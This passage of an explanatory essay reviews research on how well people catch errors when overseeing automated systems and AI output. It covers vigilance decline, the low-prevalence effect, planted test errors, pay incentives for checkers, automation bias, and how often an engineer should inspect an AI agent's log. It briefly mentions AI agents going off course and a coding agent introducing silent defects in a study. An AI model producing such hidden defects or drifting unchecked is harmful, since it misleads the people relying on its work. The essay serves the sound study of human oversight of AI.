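A radar operator whose attention wandered could miss a passing submarine, but the assistant sets her own pace and can reread a paragraph she has not taken in. According to Klein and Feltmate, the psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the research in 1971 and expected no decline in detection when signals stay in view.

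It is also unclear whether attention declines when people monitor complex displays. In experiments by Adams and colleagues, people monitored between 6 and 36 sources, any of which could produce a signal at any time. Over several hours their performance declined little or not at all, although they still missed a fair number of signals. But when Jerison had people watch three displays at once, performance began to decline from the first signal. *Vigilance and Target Detection* leaves the conflict unresolved, and people checking a report full of figures and citations could in principle show either pattern.

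The best evidence on self-paced checking comes from breast cancer screening. Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*, analysed the work of 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. The experts set their own pace and chose when to rest. Their cancer detection rate did not fall significantly over as many as 200 cases read without a break of 20 minutes or more. Over the same run of cases, their average time per woman fell from 74 seconds to 55, and the share of women they recalled for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%. Most of the recalls they avoided would have been false alarms.

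The English study's data rule out a collapse in detection but not a modest decline. Its best estimate is that every five additional cases multiplied the odds of detecting a cancer by 0.998 (confidence interval 0.994 to 1.0008), which compounds to a fall of about 4% over 100 cases. An earlier study of 148 Norwegian radiologists found a similar, statistically significant fall of 5% over the same number of cases. Over nearly 200 cases, the English study's confidence interval ranges from a fall of about a fifth to a slight rise.

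In both studies, false alarms fell much more than detections did, which fits a shift in criterion better than a loss of sensitivity. The Norwegian radiologists made 19% fewer false recalls over 100 cases.

Other studies of real work have mixed results. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe one in which airport baggage screeners who worked for up to an hour, with an optional break, detected as many simulated threats as screeners limited to 20 minutes, though performance declined over time when the bags came quickly. Sharpe and Tyndall cite research in which, within ten minutes, trained lifeguards became markedly worse at detecting drowning swimmers. Lifeguards cannot control when someone gets into trouble and have little time to notice, so their job is more like monitoring radar than reading.

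The psychologist Peter Hancock argues that the decline in attention is largely a product of experiments that force people to keep watch. The mammogram results give this some support, but the lifeguard results and the falling performance of drivers who monitor automated cars are hard to reconcile with the strong version of his claim.

The shift of criterion seems most likely to carry over to the assistant's work. After two hours of sound drafts, she may let a doubtful figure pass that she would have looked up at the start. Lapses should carry over too, since she can read a whole page without taking it in, and being able to reread it helps only if she notices. A fast event rate should matter less, unless a deadline or a growing queue sets her pace. She can reduce the load on her memory by putting the source next to the draft, so that she compares two figures on the screen instead of remembering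 one while she looks for the other.

An engineer who watches an AI agent work and has to step in before it does damage is in a situation closer to the radar operator's, because the agent sets the pace and the engineer can miss the moment to intervene.

All of this is inference from other kinds of work. Some recent studies of people working with AI address related questions but don't settle this one. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but they often missed silent ones while remaining confident. A visible failure made them more careful, though apparently not for long. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects soon after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 later on. These numbers are small, and the study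 followed people from task to task without measuring how long they had been checking. Participants could also have become less careful because they grew to trust the agent, which is a separate problem from the vigilance decrement.

Practice can also hide a decline in attention, because a beginner's improvement at the task may cancel out the effect of losing concentration. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices looked for badly written software requirements, with and without help from ChatGPT. They did better in their second session than in their first, and those who spent longer on an inspection were no more accurate.

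*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) reports on workshops in which experts checked an AI system's grading of tests. The paper notes that the experts did this only briefly, whereas real oversight involves long and repeated sessions. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) describes a method that accounts for a person's growing fatigue when deciding which cases an AI system should pass to them. But the people are simulated, and their accuracy declines because the researchers assumed that it would. A direct test would give reviewers several hours of AI-written work at their own pace, scatter similar errors randomly throughout, and compare what they catch early and late.

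### Breaks, rotation and feedback

Breaks have been studied the longest as a way to reduce the decline. In one early experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, people watched for double jumps on a clock and also pressed a button when a light flashed. A 30-second interruption every five minutes markedly reduced the decline on both tasks. Very short pauses may not be enough. In the experiment by Robison and colleagues, students who saw only a countdown had ten seconds between blocks and still got steadily worse.

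Some employers have made breaks compulsory. English guidance for cervical screening called for one every 10 to 15 minutes, and European rules limit baggage screeners to 20 to 30 minutes of continuous viewing. The mammogram study suggests that compulsory breaks may not suit self-paced work. After a break of 20 minutes or more, the experts went back to recalling more women, and after a night away they recalled more still, without detecting significantly more cancers. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting them work without interruption and rest when they choose. These experts each examined at least 5,000 women's mammograms a year, so the same freedom may not work as well for an office worker who occasionally checks drafts.

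The case for rotation is more speculative. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes moving people between tasks, or between versions of a task with and without AI, to prevent fatigue. The idea is reasonable, but the paper does not present it as tested. The trial that produced the English mammogram data tested a related idea on a large scale. Two experts read each batch, and in half the trial the second expert read it in reverse order, so that the cases one expert reached last would be among the first for the other. Reversing the order made no difference to cancer detection, as one would expect if the readers' performance was not declining much anyway.

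The same proposal includes tracking whether reviewers spend less time on each item while approving just as many, as a sign of waning attention. This could be misleading, because the mammogram readers became a quarter faster with no significant loss of detection. An employer would need to know how many errors reviewers miss before treating faster reviews as a warning.

Keeping the monitor active helps up to a point. Hemmerich and colleagues cite an experiment in which performance declined under low and high mental load but held steady under moderate load, although a later attempt did not reproduce this. Rewards during a session produced only a brief improvement. Adding a second task does not reliably prevent the decline either. In *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* (Rann and Almor, 2025), people detected targets while doing a simulated driving task.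 Their performance still declined on some measures within about 12 minutes, and the pattern depended on how fast the targets came.

Feedback has produced some of the strongest results. Robison and colleagues review many experiments in which it improved detection or reduced the decline, and a few in which it had no effect. Sometimes the benefit continued after the feedback stopped. Even false feedback has helped, which suggests that part of the effect comes from motivation rather than from learning what a signal looks like.

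An assistant who checks drafts for errors rarely gets feedback on her accuracy, because she sees only the errors she catches. To score her, her office would need to give her drafts whose errors it already knew. Airports insert images of fake weapons into scans of real bags partly for this reason.

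## Why checking gets harder as errors get rarer

Real weapons are very rare in luggage, and their rarity makes screeners more likely to miss them. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect: people miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it turns up less often. For someone checking AI drafts, the relevant measure is error prevalence, the share of items that contain an error, which falls every time the drafting tool improves.

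Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated the effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. They cut the share of trials with a target from 50% to 1%, and the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota's *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

This is a different problem from the decline in attention over a long session. In most vigilance experiments the signal is brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the expert moves on, as *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out. The low-prevalence effect also appears without a long watch. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 39 students sorted images of blood cells into cancerous and healthy ones.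 Before each block of 48 images, the researchers told the students whether 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells were cancerous. The students missed a larger share of the cancerous cells in the blocks that had fewer of them, and tiredness could not explain the difference because the blocks came in random order.

Errors can be rare even when the tool is mediocre. Suppose each of the assistant's drafts has sixty figures, names and dates, and one draft in five contains a single wrong figure. Then only one in 300 of these details is wrong. Screening finds breast cancer about as rarely in North America, in three or four of every 1,000 women. Nobody has established whether a reader's expectations depend on the rate per draft or the rate per detail.

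### Missing a larger share of fewer errors

Applied to 1,000 items, the 2005 results look like this:

| | 50% of items faulty | 1% of items faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty items | 500 | 10 |
| Share missed | 7% | 30% |
| Errors missed | 35 | 3 |
| Errors caught | 465 | 7 |
| Items checked per error caught | about 2 | about 143 |

The share of errors missed more than quadruples, but the number missed falls from 35 to 3. If these rates held for AI drafts, an employer would be much better off with the more accurate tool.

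The employer would not get the full benefit of the improvement, though. Errors became 50 times rarer, but missed errors became only about 12 times rarer. If people had still caught 93% of the targets, they would have missed fewer than one per 1,000 items instead of three. In the earlier model, p·h drops from 46.5% to 0.7%, so a checker now reads 143 items for each error caught. A check that was easily worth doing before may no longer be.

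A better tool leads to more missed errors only if the share missed grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If the tool makes half as many errors, the checker would have to miss more than twice the share. This did not happen in the 2005 experiment, but it could happen when targets become extremely rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a study of people playing a baggage-screening game. They found 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If an item appeared in 1% of 100,000 bags and players missed 8% of them, they would miss 80. If it appeared in 0.15% of the bags and they missed 73%, they would miss about 110. These frequencies are the cutoffs for the two groups, so they make the increase in misses as large as possible.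 The study also compared common and rare items within one game, so it doesn't show what happens when all items become rarer together.

These experiments also change only how often targets appear, but a better AI tool makes errors rarer and changes which kinds remain. If developers remove the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be harder to recognise. The checker's sensitivity will then fall, which would add to the low-prevalence effect.

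Scores on a test full of errors overstate how well reviewers will do at work, where errors are rarer. A reviewer who catches 93% of the faults when half the items are faulty may catch far fewer on the job.

### Why people miss rare errors

Most of the research suggests that when targets are rare, people change their criterion, the amount of evidence they want before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared searches in which targets appeared on 1% to 30% of trials, mostly 2% to 5%, with searches in which they appeared on about half. The criterion was more conservative when targets were rare, by 1.80 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.46 to 2.14). Sensitivity did not reliably change (estimated difference 0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). The shift in criterion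 grew with the gap in prevalence and did not differ reliably between novices and professionals such as radiologists.

The size of the shift is less certain than its direction. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, which can happen when studies with weak results go unpublished. Caruso and colleagues attribute this pattern mostly to real differences between the studies. They found roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria but could use fewer than half, because the rest did not report enough data. Even so, they predict that a new study would find a shift in the same direction, though its size could range from tiny to twice the average.

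Raising the criterion can be sensible. Under signal detection theory, the criterion that keeps the total cost of errors lowest is

c = ln[((1 − p)/p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)] / d′

where p is the error prevalence. Take a checker with a d′ of 2.0 who treats the two kinds of mistake as equally bad. When half the items are faulty, the best criterion is 0, and the checker catches 84% of errors. When 1% are faulty, the best criterion is 2.3, and the checker catches only about 10%. That sounds negligent, but keeping the old criterion would mean about 157 false alarms per 1,000 items to catch seven or eight more errors. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the best criterion at 1% prevalence is 0 again. The danger is that people become more conservative because errors are rare, even when the harm from a miss is great enough that they should not.

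People may also stop looking sooner. In an eye-tracking experiment, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had people search for two letters, each present on 10% of trials. In the ordinary condition, people missed 32% of the targets, and they had never looked at just over half of the ones they missed. Someone checking a report could likewise skim past the paragraph with the error, or read it and decide that it was fine. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* also describes evidence that people sometimes get into the habit of pressing the "absent" button too quickly. An "approve" button could encourage the same habit.

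A newer explanation is that people's minds wander when there is little to find. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) asked 60 people to search for a letter that appeared on either 10% or 50% of trials. After a quarter of the trials, they asked participants whether they had been thinking about the task. People were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. On one of two measures of fit, however, models with and without a direct effect of prevalence fit too similarly to tell which was better. Mind wandering is also hard to reconcile with the pooled results, because lapses of attention should lower measured sensitivity as well as raise the criterion. It probably explains some of the misses, but the evidence that it explains most of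 them comes from one small study.

Feedback makes the effect stronger, even though it works well against the decline in attention. When people learned after every trial whether they had been right, the shift in criterion was larger by almost one standard deviation. Caruso and colleagues suggest that when targets are rare, most of this feedback confirms that nothing was there, so people learn to expect nothing. Feedback given after a block of trials had no reliable effect on the criterion, but all six estimates came from one publication. An office that wants to give its checkers feedback could therefore try a weekly score before trying feedback on every draft.

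### From images to reading

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people searching pictures for a target, such as a letter among other letters or a weapon in a bag, usually for a few seconds. The assistant reads for half an hour and can reread a paragraph or open a source to settle a doubt, so it is unclear whether the low-prevalence effect applies to her.

The effect also occurs outside visual search. The studies that Caruso and colleagues review include people judging whether two photographs show the same face and people watching for hazards on the road. Epping and colleagues also found it in paid work, in a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users label medical images in contests for small prizes. Participants again classified single blood cells, so they didn't have to search a crowded picture. Of the images without known answers, 20% showed cancerous cells.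 These were mixed with images that had known answers and came with feedback, of which either 20% or 50% showed cancerous cells.

When 20% of the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the labellers missed about 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells in the other images and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the healthy ones. When half the feedback images showed cancerous cells, the labellers missed fewer cancerous cells but wrongly flagged more healthy ones. The other images were the same in both cases, so the feedback must have changed what the labellers expected to see or how readily they reported cancerous cells.

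Adding more checkers may not solve the problem, because rarity biases them all in the same direction. In another experiment that Epping and colleagues reanalysed, 10% of the cells were cancerous and the average person missed 51.1% of them. A majority vote makes this slightly worse. If each of three people independently has a 48.9% chance of catching a cancerous cell, the chance that at least two catch it is 0.489³ + 3 × 0.489² × 0.511, or about 48.4%, and more voters lower it further. Voting still helped at less extreme rates. In the field experiment, the researchers did better by asking each person for a probability instead of a yes or no, correcting the answers for that person's bias, and then correcting the group's average. With 20% of the feedback images positive, the group then missed about 9% of the cancerous cells and wrongly flagged about 3% of the healthy ones.

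The strongest reason to doubt that the low-prevalence effect applies to reading is that it can depend on feedback. In some tasks the effect disappears when people get no feedback. It can even reverse when people sort items into categories with vague boundaries. As clear examples become rarer, people start to count borderline ones. The assistant gets very little feedback, so as blatant errors disappear from her drafts, she might begin to flag awkward phrasing or mild bias that she used to let pass. This seems more likely for faults that are a matter of degree than for a wrong date.

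No published experiment seems to vary how often errors occur in prose or code and count how many reviewers miss. Until one does, the 7% and 30% from 2005 should not be treated as error rates for an office. The mechanisms are more likely to apply there than the numbers are. A reader also has to decide when to stop looking and whether a slightly odd figure is worth looking up, and a long run of sound drafts could affect both decisions. If she checks every figure against its source, however it looks, the criterion has much less room to shift, because the figure either matches or it doesn't.

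### Planting errors

Researchers have tried many ways of helping people find rare targets, with little success. Becker and colleagues list several failures, including filming people while they searched and showing them which parts of the screen they had not looked at. Having two people search the same display helped in some studies but not in others. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and colleagues tested seven changes to the task in 2007, and only one increased the detection of rare targets. They added short bursts of trials in which targets were common and people received feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

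Telling people that they are doing badly has a similar drawback. Kunar and colleagues had 60 people without medical training look for cancers in mammograms, 4% of which contained one. A third of the participants were falsely told that they were missing about 40% of the cancers, while most people missed 20%. This group missed fewer cancers than a group that received no feedback, but it raised more false alarms and was not reliably better or worse at telling mammograms with cancer from those without. In a second experiment, false feedback about both kinds of error increased false alarms without reducing misses. Stressing the medical importance of the task reduced misses. An office could honestly stress the importance of its own checks, although it is unclear how long the benefit would last.

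Threat image projection is a more systematic method, in which airports insert fake weapons into scans of real bags. When a screener reports one, the software immediately shows that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor individual screeners, and in the United States those whose monthly score drops too low must retrain. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system and screeners found the work more engaging. Much of the performance data is classified, so outsiders cannot easily tell how well the system works or which settings work best.

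Becker and colleagues tested the idea under controlled conditions by having students search for a T among Ls, with a T present on 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with a planted T to 250 ordinary ones made the students better at finding the Ts in the ordinary trials. The extra trials helped about equally whether they were scattered throughout or came in one burst, and false alarms stayed very rare.

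The next experiment revealed a serious limitation. The students now searched for two targets, a T and an O. When the researchers planted only Ts for a student, that student got better at finding Ts but not Os. When they planted both, the benefit for each letter depended on how often they planted it. Eye tracking showed that students looked first at shapes resembling the letter they had seen planted most often, which may explain these results. They did not inspect more shapes overall, so they were searching in a different order, not more thoroughly.

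Planting therefore works best when the office already knows what errors to expect. If it plants wrong figures in the assistant's drafts, she will probably get better at spotting wrong figures, but she may not get better at noticing a missing objection that matters or a real citation that does not support its sentence. The planted targets do not have to be exact copies of the real ones. In Wolfe's earlier experiment, people searched for guns and knives, and the planted weapons were different guns and knives from the real targets. Becker and colleagues think that varied examples might prepare people for a whole category, such as weapons, but they have not tested this. A report could be wrong in ways nobody has thought of, so it is unclear what the equivalent category would be.

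The office can also use planted errors to measure the assistant's catch rate, which it cannot learn from her routine checks. If it plants 50 errors and she catches 40, her rate appears to be 80%. But if the real errors are subtler than the planted ones, she may catch a much smaller share of them, and the office will underestimate how many bad drafts she passes.

Planting errors is not clearly better than adding a second reader either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each image. An office that plants errors also has to remove every one the checker misses, or they will go out with the finished work.

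### Paying people to check

Checkers sometimes miss errors even when they try to find them. A more accurate tool also gives them less reason to try, at least if their pay depends on results.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, model a worker who receives AI output and decides how much effort, e, to put into checking it. The AI is wrong with probability p, and the worker catches an error with probability q(e), which rises with effort. The final output is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the worker misses it, so its accuracy is

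1 − p(1 − q(e))

Suppose the employer cannot see the effort and pays a bonus b for each correct output. Effort costs the worker c(e), in time and tedium. The worker's expected gain is then b[1 − p(1 − q(e))] − c(e). More effort is worthwhile until the extra pay it brings equals its extra cost:

b·p·q′(e) = c′(e)

The employer therefore has to offer a bonus of b = c′(e)/(p·q′(e)). For a given level of effort, c′ and q′ are fixed, so the bonus is proportional to 1/p. If the AI makes a tenth as many errors, the bonus has to be ten times as large to get the same effort.

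The following figures use the paper's simplest functions, q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, with costs in dollars. The employer wants an effort of 0.8, which catches 80% of errors and costs the worker 32 cents per item.

| AI error rate | Bonus needed per correct item | Expected pay with no checking | Expected pay with checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $4 | $3.20 | $3.84 |
| 1% | $80 | $79.20 | $79.84 |
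| 0.1% | $800 | $799.20 | $799.84 |

Checking adds 64 cents to the worker's pay in every row. Nearly all the rest of the pay is for outputs that the AI got right by itself.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School described this problem in 2025 and called it the human-AI contracting paradox. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* says it could lead firms to delay adopting a better tool, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged. Any of these could be rational for the firm even if a careful person working with the better tool would produce the best results. Wharton adds that firms benefit from tools with predictable weak spots, because people can concentrate their checking there.

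Spot checks do not solve the problem if the employer pays for correct answers on a random sample, since the AI gets most of those right too. Yin and colleagues prove that for a worker who cares only about average pay, any scheme in which pay rises linearly with the number of correct outputs needs payments that grow at least as fast as 1/p. More elaborate schemes based on accuracy also fail, although their proven bound grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/p.

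These results depend on the model's assumption that pay cannot be negative. At an error rate of 1%, fining the worker $80 for each wrong item would create the same incentive as the $80 bonus, but a worker who checked properly would pay only 16 cents per item in fines on average. Few people would accept a job with such fines, which might be illegal in many places.

The proof about more elaborate schemes also assumes that one pay rule has to work at every error rate. An employer who knows the error rate can do better by judging many items together. With the same functions and an error rate of 1%, a single bonus of about $97.50 for 100 error-free items is enough to make 0.8 the worker's best level of effort. The expected cost is about 80 cents per item instead of almost $80. This works only if the employer eventually finds out whether all 100 items were correct and the worker doesn't learn of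 a mistake partway through, since a worker who had already lost the bonus would have no reason to keep checking.

The assistant's position is closer to the second arrangement than to piecework. She could lose her job or her employer's trust over one bad report, so she has a reason to check even when errors are rare. The paradox is more serious for people paid by the item and for anyone whose missed errors are never discovered.

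Another possibility is to reward people for finding rare errors. In a search task where some targets appeared more often than others, *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that unequal rewards helped people detect the rare ones, though a target's frequency had a stronger effect than its reward. But a worker paid only for finding real errors can still earn little when there are almost none.

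Yin and colleagues propose to plant errors and pay for those. With probability ρ, the employer deliberately makes the AI's output wrong, and the worker receives a bonus for correcting it. For a worker who cares only about average pay, the condition becomes

ρ·b·q′(e) = c′(e)

When the bonus is paid for correcting planted errors, the checker's effort no longer depends on the AI's own error rate. If the employer plants errors in 5% of items and pays $16 for each one corrected, effort stays at 0.8 and the bonuses cost an average of 64 cents per item, whether the AI is wrong 20% of the time or 0.1%. Preparing the planted items costs extra.

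This works only if the employer knows the right answer to each planted item and knows roughly how workers respond to pay. Workers must also be unable to tell planted errors from ordinary work without checking. If they can partly tell, the scheme weakens gradually. In the example, a worker who thinks an ordinary item has a 4% chance of being planted, instead of 5%, would reduce effort from 0.8 to 0.64. A worker who can always tell would check only the planted items. The paper's experiments use real survey and protein data but simulate the workers, so they do not show how people would behave.

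Another assumption of the model is that a worker who tries harder becomes better at catching every kind of error. The experiments with planted letters give a reason to doubt this, because people directed their search towards whatever the researchers had planted. The bonus would strengthen that tendency, since workers earn it only for catching planted errors. Yin and colleagues suggest planting real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected, which would look more natural than invented ones. An office could collect a varied set this way, but the set would contain only the kinds of error that someone had already caught.

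## Complacency and automation bias

A worker paid for correct outputs may know how often the tool fails and decide that checking is not worth the effort. Other people check too little without deciding to, because the tool has worked so far and they have other things to do.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its failure rate and the stakes warrant. Automation bias means acting on an automated cue instead of seeking and weighing the evidence oneself. The two often occur together, since someone who never opens a source will usually accept the figure that cites it. But automation bias can also occur without complacency, as when someone opens the source, sees a different number, and uses the tool's figure anyway.

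Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. Suppose the assistant's office gives her a second tool that highlights doubtful figures in a draft and recommends replacements. If she passes a wrong figure because the tool did not highlight it, she makes an omission error. If she follows the tool's recommendation to replace a correct figure with a wrong one, she makes a commission error.

### Watching a machine that seldom fails

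Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported the founding experiment on complacency in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (1993). Participants in a flight simulation kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults. The system sometimes failed to correct a fault, and participants had to notice and correct it themselves. The system's reliability stayed constant for some participants and switched between high and low every ten minutes for others.

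People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability varied, but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the engine was their only task, people detected failures very well whether or not reliability varied. So they could recognise the failures, and the problem was probably how they divided their attention between the tasks.

The automation in that experiment failed often by the standards of real equipment. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996), in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, tested automation that failed only once. People who had other tasks to do were more likely to miss the failure if it came late in the session. Each participant had only one hit or miss, so the result can't show whether any individual had lost sensitivity, become more reluctant to report a failure or briefly stopped paying attention.

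### Missed events and wrong advice

To find out whether an automated aid causes omission errors, researchers need to know how many of the same events people would miss without it. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment that made this comparison. Eighty students flew eight simulated flights of about eight minutes each. They tracked a moving circle with a joystick, pressed a button when they passed a point on the map, and responded when a gauge went into the red. Half had an aid that displayed the action to take at each event. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always right.

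Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six (3%). Both groups watched the same displays for the same length of time, so an ordinary decline in attention cannot explain the gap.

The students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65%, although the gauges or the map showed that each one was wrong. Afterwards, they estimated that about 82% of the aid's instructions were correct, so they did not think it was infallible. The true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the task made more errors of both kinds, though this correlation does not show which came first.

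Even so, the aid helped overall. Students who had it handled 88.7 of the 100 events correctly, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about 11 more right among the 88 events where the aid worked and about six fewer among the 12 where it failed. If those rates stayed the same, the aid would have stopped being useful once it failed on about one event in five. That threshold is approximate because the experimenters scored the events where the aid failed differently from the others, and people might watch more closely if it failed more often. The calculation also counts all errors as equally bad, which would be a poor assumption in a real cockpit.

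Professional pilots made commission errors too. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flights, the experimenters reminded the pilots that five other indicators of a fire were available. Nearly all of them shut down an engine. Yet on a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that the alert alone was not enough to diagnose a fire and that it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs.

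Skitka tested whether adding a second person reduces errors by comparing 48 students working alone with 48 pairs, in which the co-pilot monitored the same displays while solving multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. Adding the word "Verify" to every instruction made no difference either, nor did telling people that they must verify instructions rather than that they could.

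Students whose training explained the two kinds of error followed 2.59 of the six wrong instructions on average, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary training, but the explanation did not reduce omission errors. This may be because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look for an event that the aid has missed.

Aids that recommend an action may be riskier than aids that only describe the situation. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) describes a study of pilots dealing with ice on an aircraft. One aid identified where the ice was, while another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right, and when they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, but the aid that recommended a response did more harm. Manzey and colleagues did not find this pattern in their own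 experiment with 56 engineering students, where complacency and automation bias appeared no matter how much of the work the aid did.

### Training people with failures

Most users of AI tools have seen a warning that the tool can fail. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), compared such a warning with direct experience of failure. They used a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stayed visible for only ten seconds, so the record of clicks showed what people had looked at.

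The researchers warned all 24 engineering students that the aid could fail. During training, half of them also saw it miss two of ten faults, while for the others it worked perfectly. In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth. The researchers excluded one student from the analysis for not following instructions.

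Before the first failure, students who had experienced misses made 19 checks a minute when no alarm was showing, compared with 14 for those who had only received the warning. When the aid missed the tenth fault, 80% of the warned group failed to respond in time, compared with 18% of the group that had seen misses. At the thirteenth fault the figures were 22% and 18%. The warned group had apparently learned from a single real failure what the others had learned in training. Each group had about ten people, so the percentages show a large effect but not its exact size.

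Training with missed alarms did not protect people from wrong diagnoses. About 74% of the students carried out the wrong repair for the fourteenth fault, with almost no difference between the groups. In an earlier experiment from the same laboratory, people instead saw the aid make wrong diagnoses during training. They then checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not monitor more closely when no alarm was showing. In both experiments, people learned to distrust only the function they had seen fail.

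The planted letters in the experiment by Becker and colleagues had a similarly narrow effect, so training that exposes people to failures would need to include every kind they are meant to catch.

The rates also vary widely between similar experiments. Manzey and colleagues report that only 21% of the 24 participants in a companion study on the same simulator followed a wrong diagnosis. Neither 21% nor 74% is a reliable estimate of how often people follow bad advice in general.

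### Attention as a common cause

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. A person with several tasks shifts attention away from the one that the machine seems to be handling, and has no reason to shift it back as long as the machine works. A failure can bring that attention back. Later experiments by Manzey and colleagues fit this account, since failures changed people's behaviour more than a period of good performance did.

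Click records also support the account. Students who caught the wrong diagnosis in the 2008 experiment had checked 89% of the relevant readings for the first nine faults, when the aid was working. Students who followed the wrong diagnosis had checked only 49% for those earlier faults.

But about one in five of the students who carried out the wrong repair had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so too little checking does not explain every case. Manzey and colleagues suggest that people may see the contradiction and decide to believe the aid, or may look at a reading without taking it in. The record of clicks is the same either way. Asking people what the reading was would help to tell the two explanations apart, because someone who had discounted it should remember that it disagreed with the aid.

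Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as beginners, that simple practice does not overcome it, and that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. Skitka's results are consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate", since even the students who had learned about the errors followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

### When looking less is sensible

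Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers were too quick to call people complacent. In a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes, they argue that calling operators complacent blames them for missing a signal, when the behaviour may be "the fault of poor systems design". They start from the fact that nobody can watch everything at once. A sensible operator looks less often at equipment that seldom fails and will therefore miss some of its failures, so a missed failure alone does not show that the operator looked too little.

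A simple calculation shows how this works. Suppose an engineer supervises an AI agent on a long job while doing other work. Each look at the agent's log takes k minutes. The agent goes off course λ times a minute on average, and every minute it stays off course wastes c minutes of work. If the engineer looks every τ minutes, a fault runs for an average of τ/2 minutes before the engineer sees it. The cost per minute is then about

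k/τ + λ·c·τ/2

The first term is the cost of looking and the second is the cost of faults. Their sum is lowest when

τ = √(2k/(λ·c))

If k and c are both 1 and the agent goes off course once every 50 minutes, the engineer should look every 10 minutes. If the agent improves until it goes off course once every 5,000 minutes, the engineer should look every 100 minutes. The agent is 100 times more reliable, so the engineer should look a tenth as often. The average fault now runs for 50 minutes instead of 5.

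A manager who learned that a fault had run for 90 minutes might call the engineer complacent, although the engineer had followed the best possible schedule by checking every 100 minutes. But if each minute off course did 100 times as much damage, the best interval would be 10 minutes, and an engineer who still checked every 100 minutes would be complacent.

Parasuraman and colleagues did not answer this objection, because they recorded which failures people caught but not how often they looked. Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They calculated the best way to divide attention in a similar flight simulation and applied the result to data from an earlier experiment. In their model, unlike in the engineer's case, the best strategy was the same however reliable the automation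 was. The standard therefore depends on how the modeller sets up the task and its penalties.

People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. If growing complacency had caused their poor performance, their monitoring should have got worse as they became used to a machine that worked. Bagheri and Jamieson therefore concluded that complacency was not the explanation.

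Bahner and colleagues recorded what students looked at, which is a clear advance over counting misses, and compared it with the readings needed to verify a diagnosis completely. This comparison doesn't show whether complete verification was worth the effort. The students also had to record a reading every minute and react to a symbol on the screen, and they received €40 however well they did. Because neither a wrong repair nor a late reaction reduced their pay, nobody can calculate how much checking was best.

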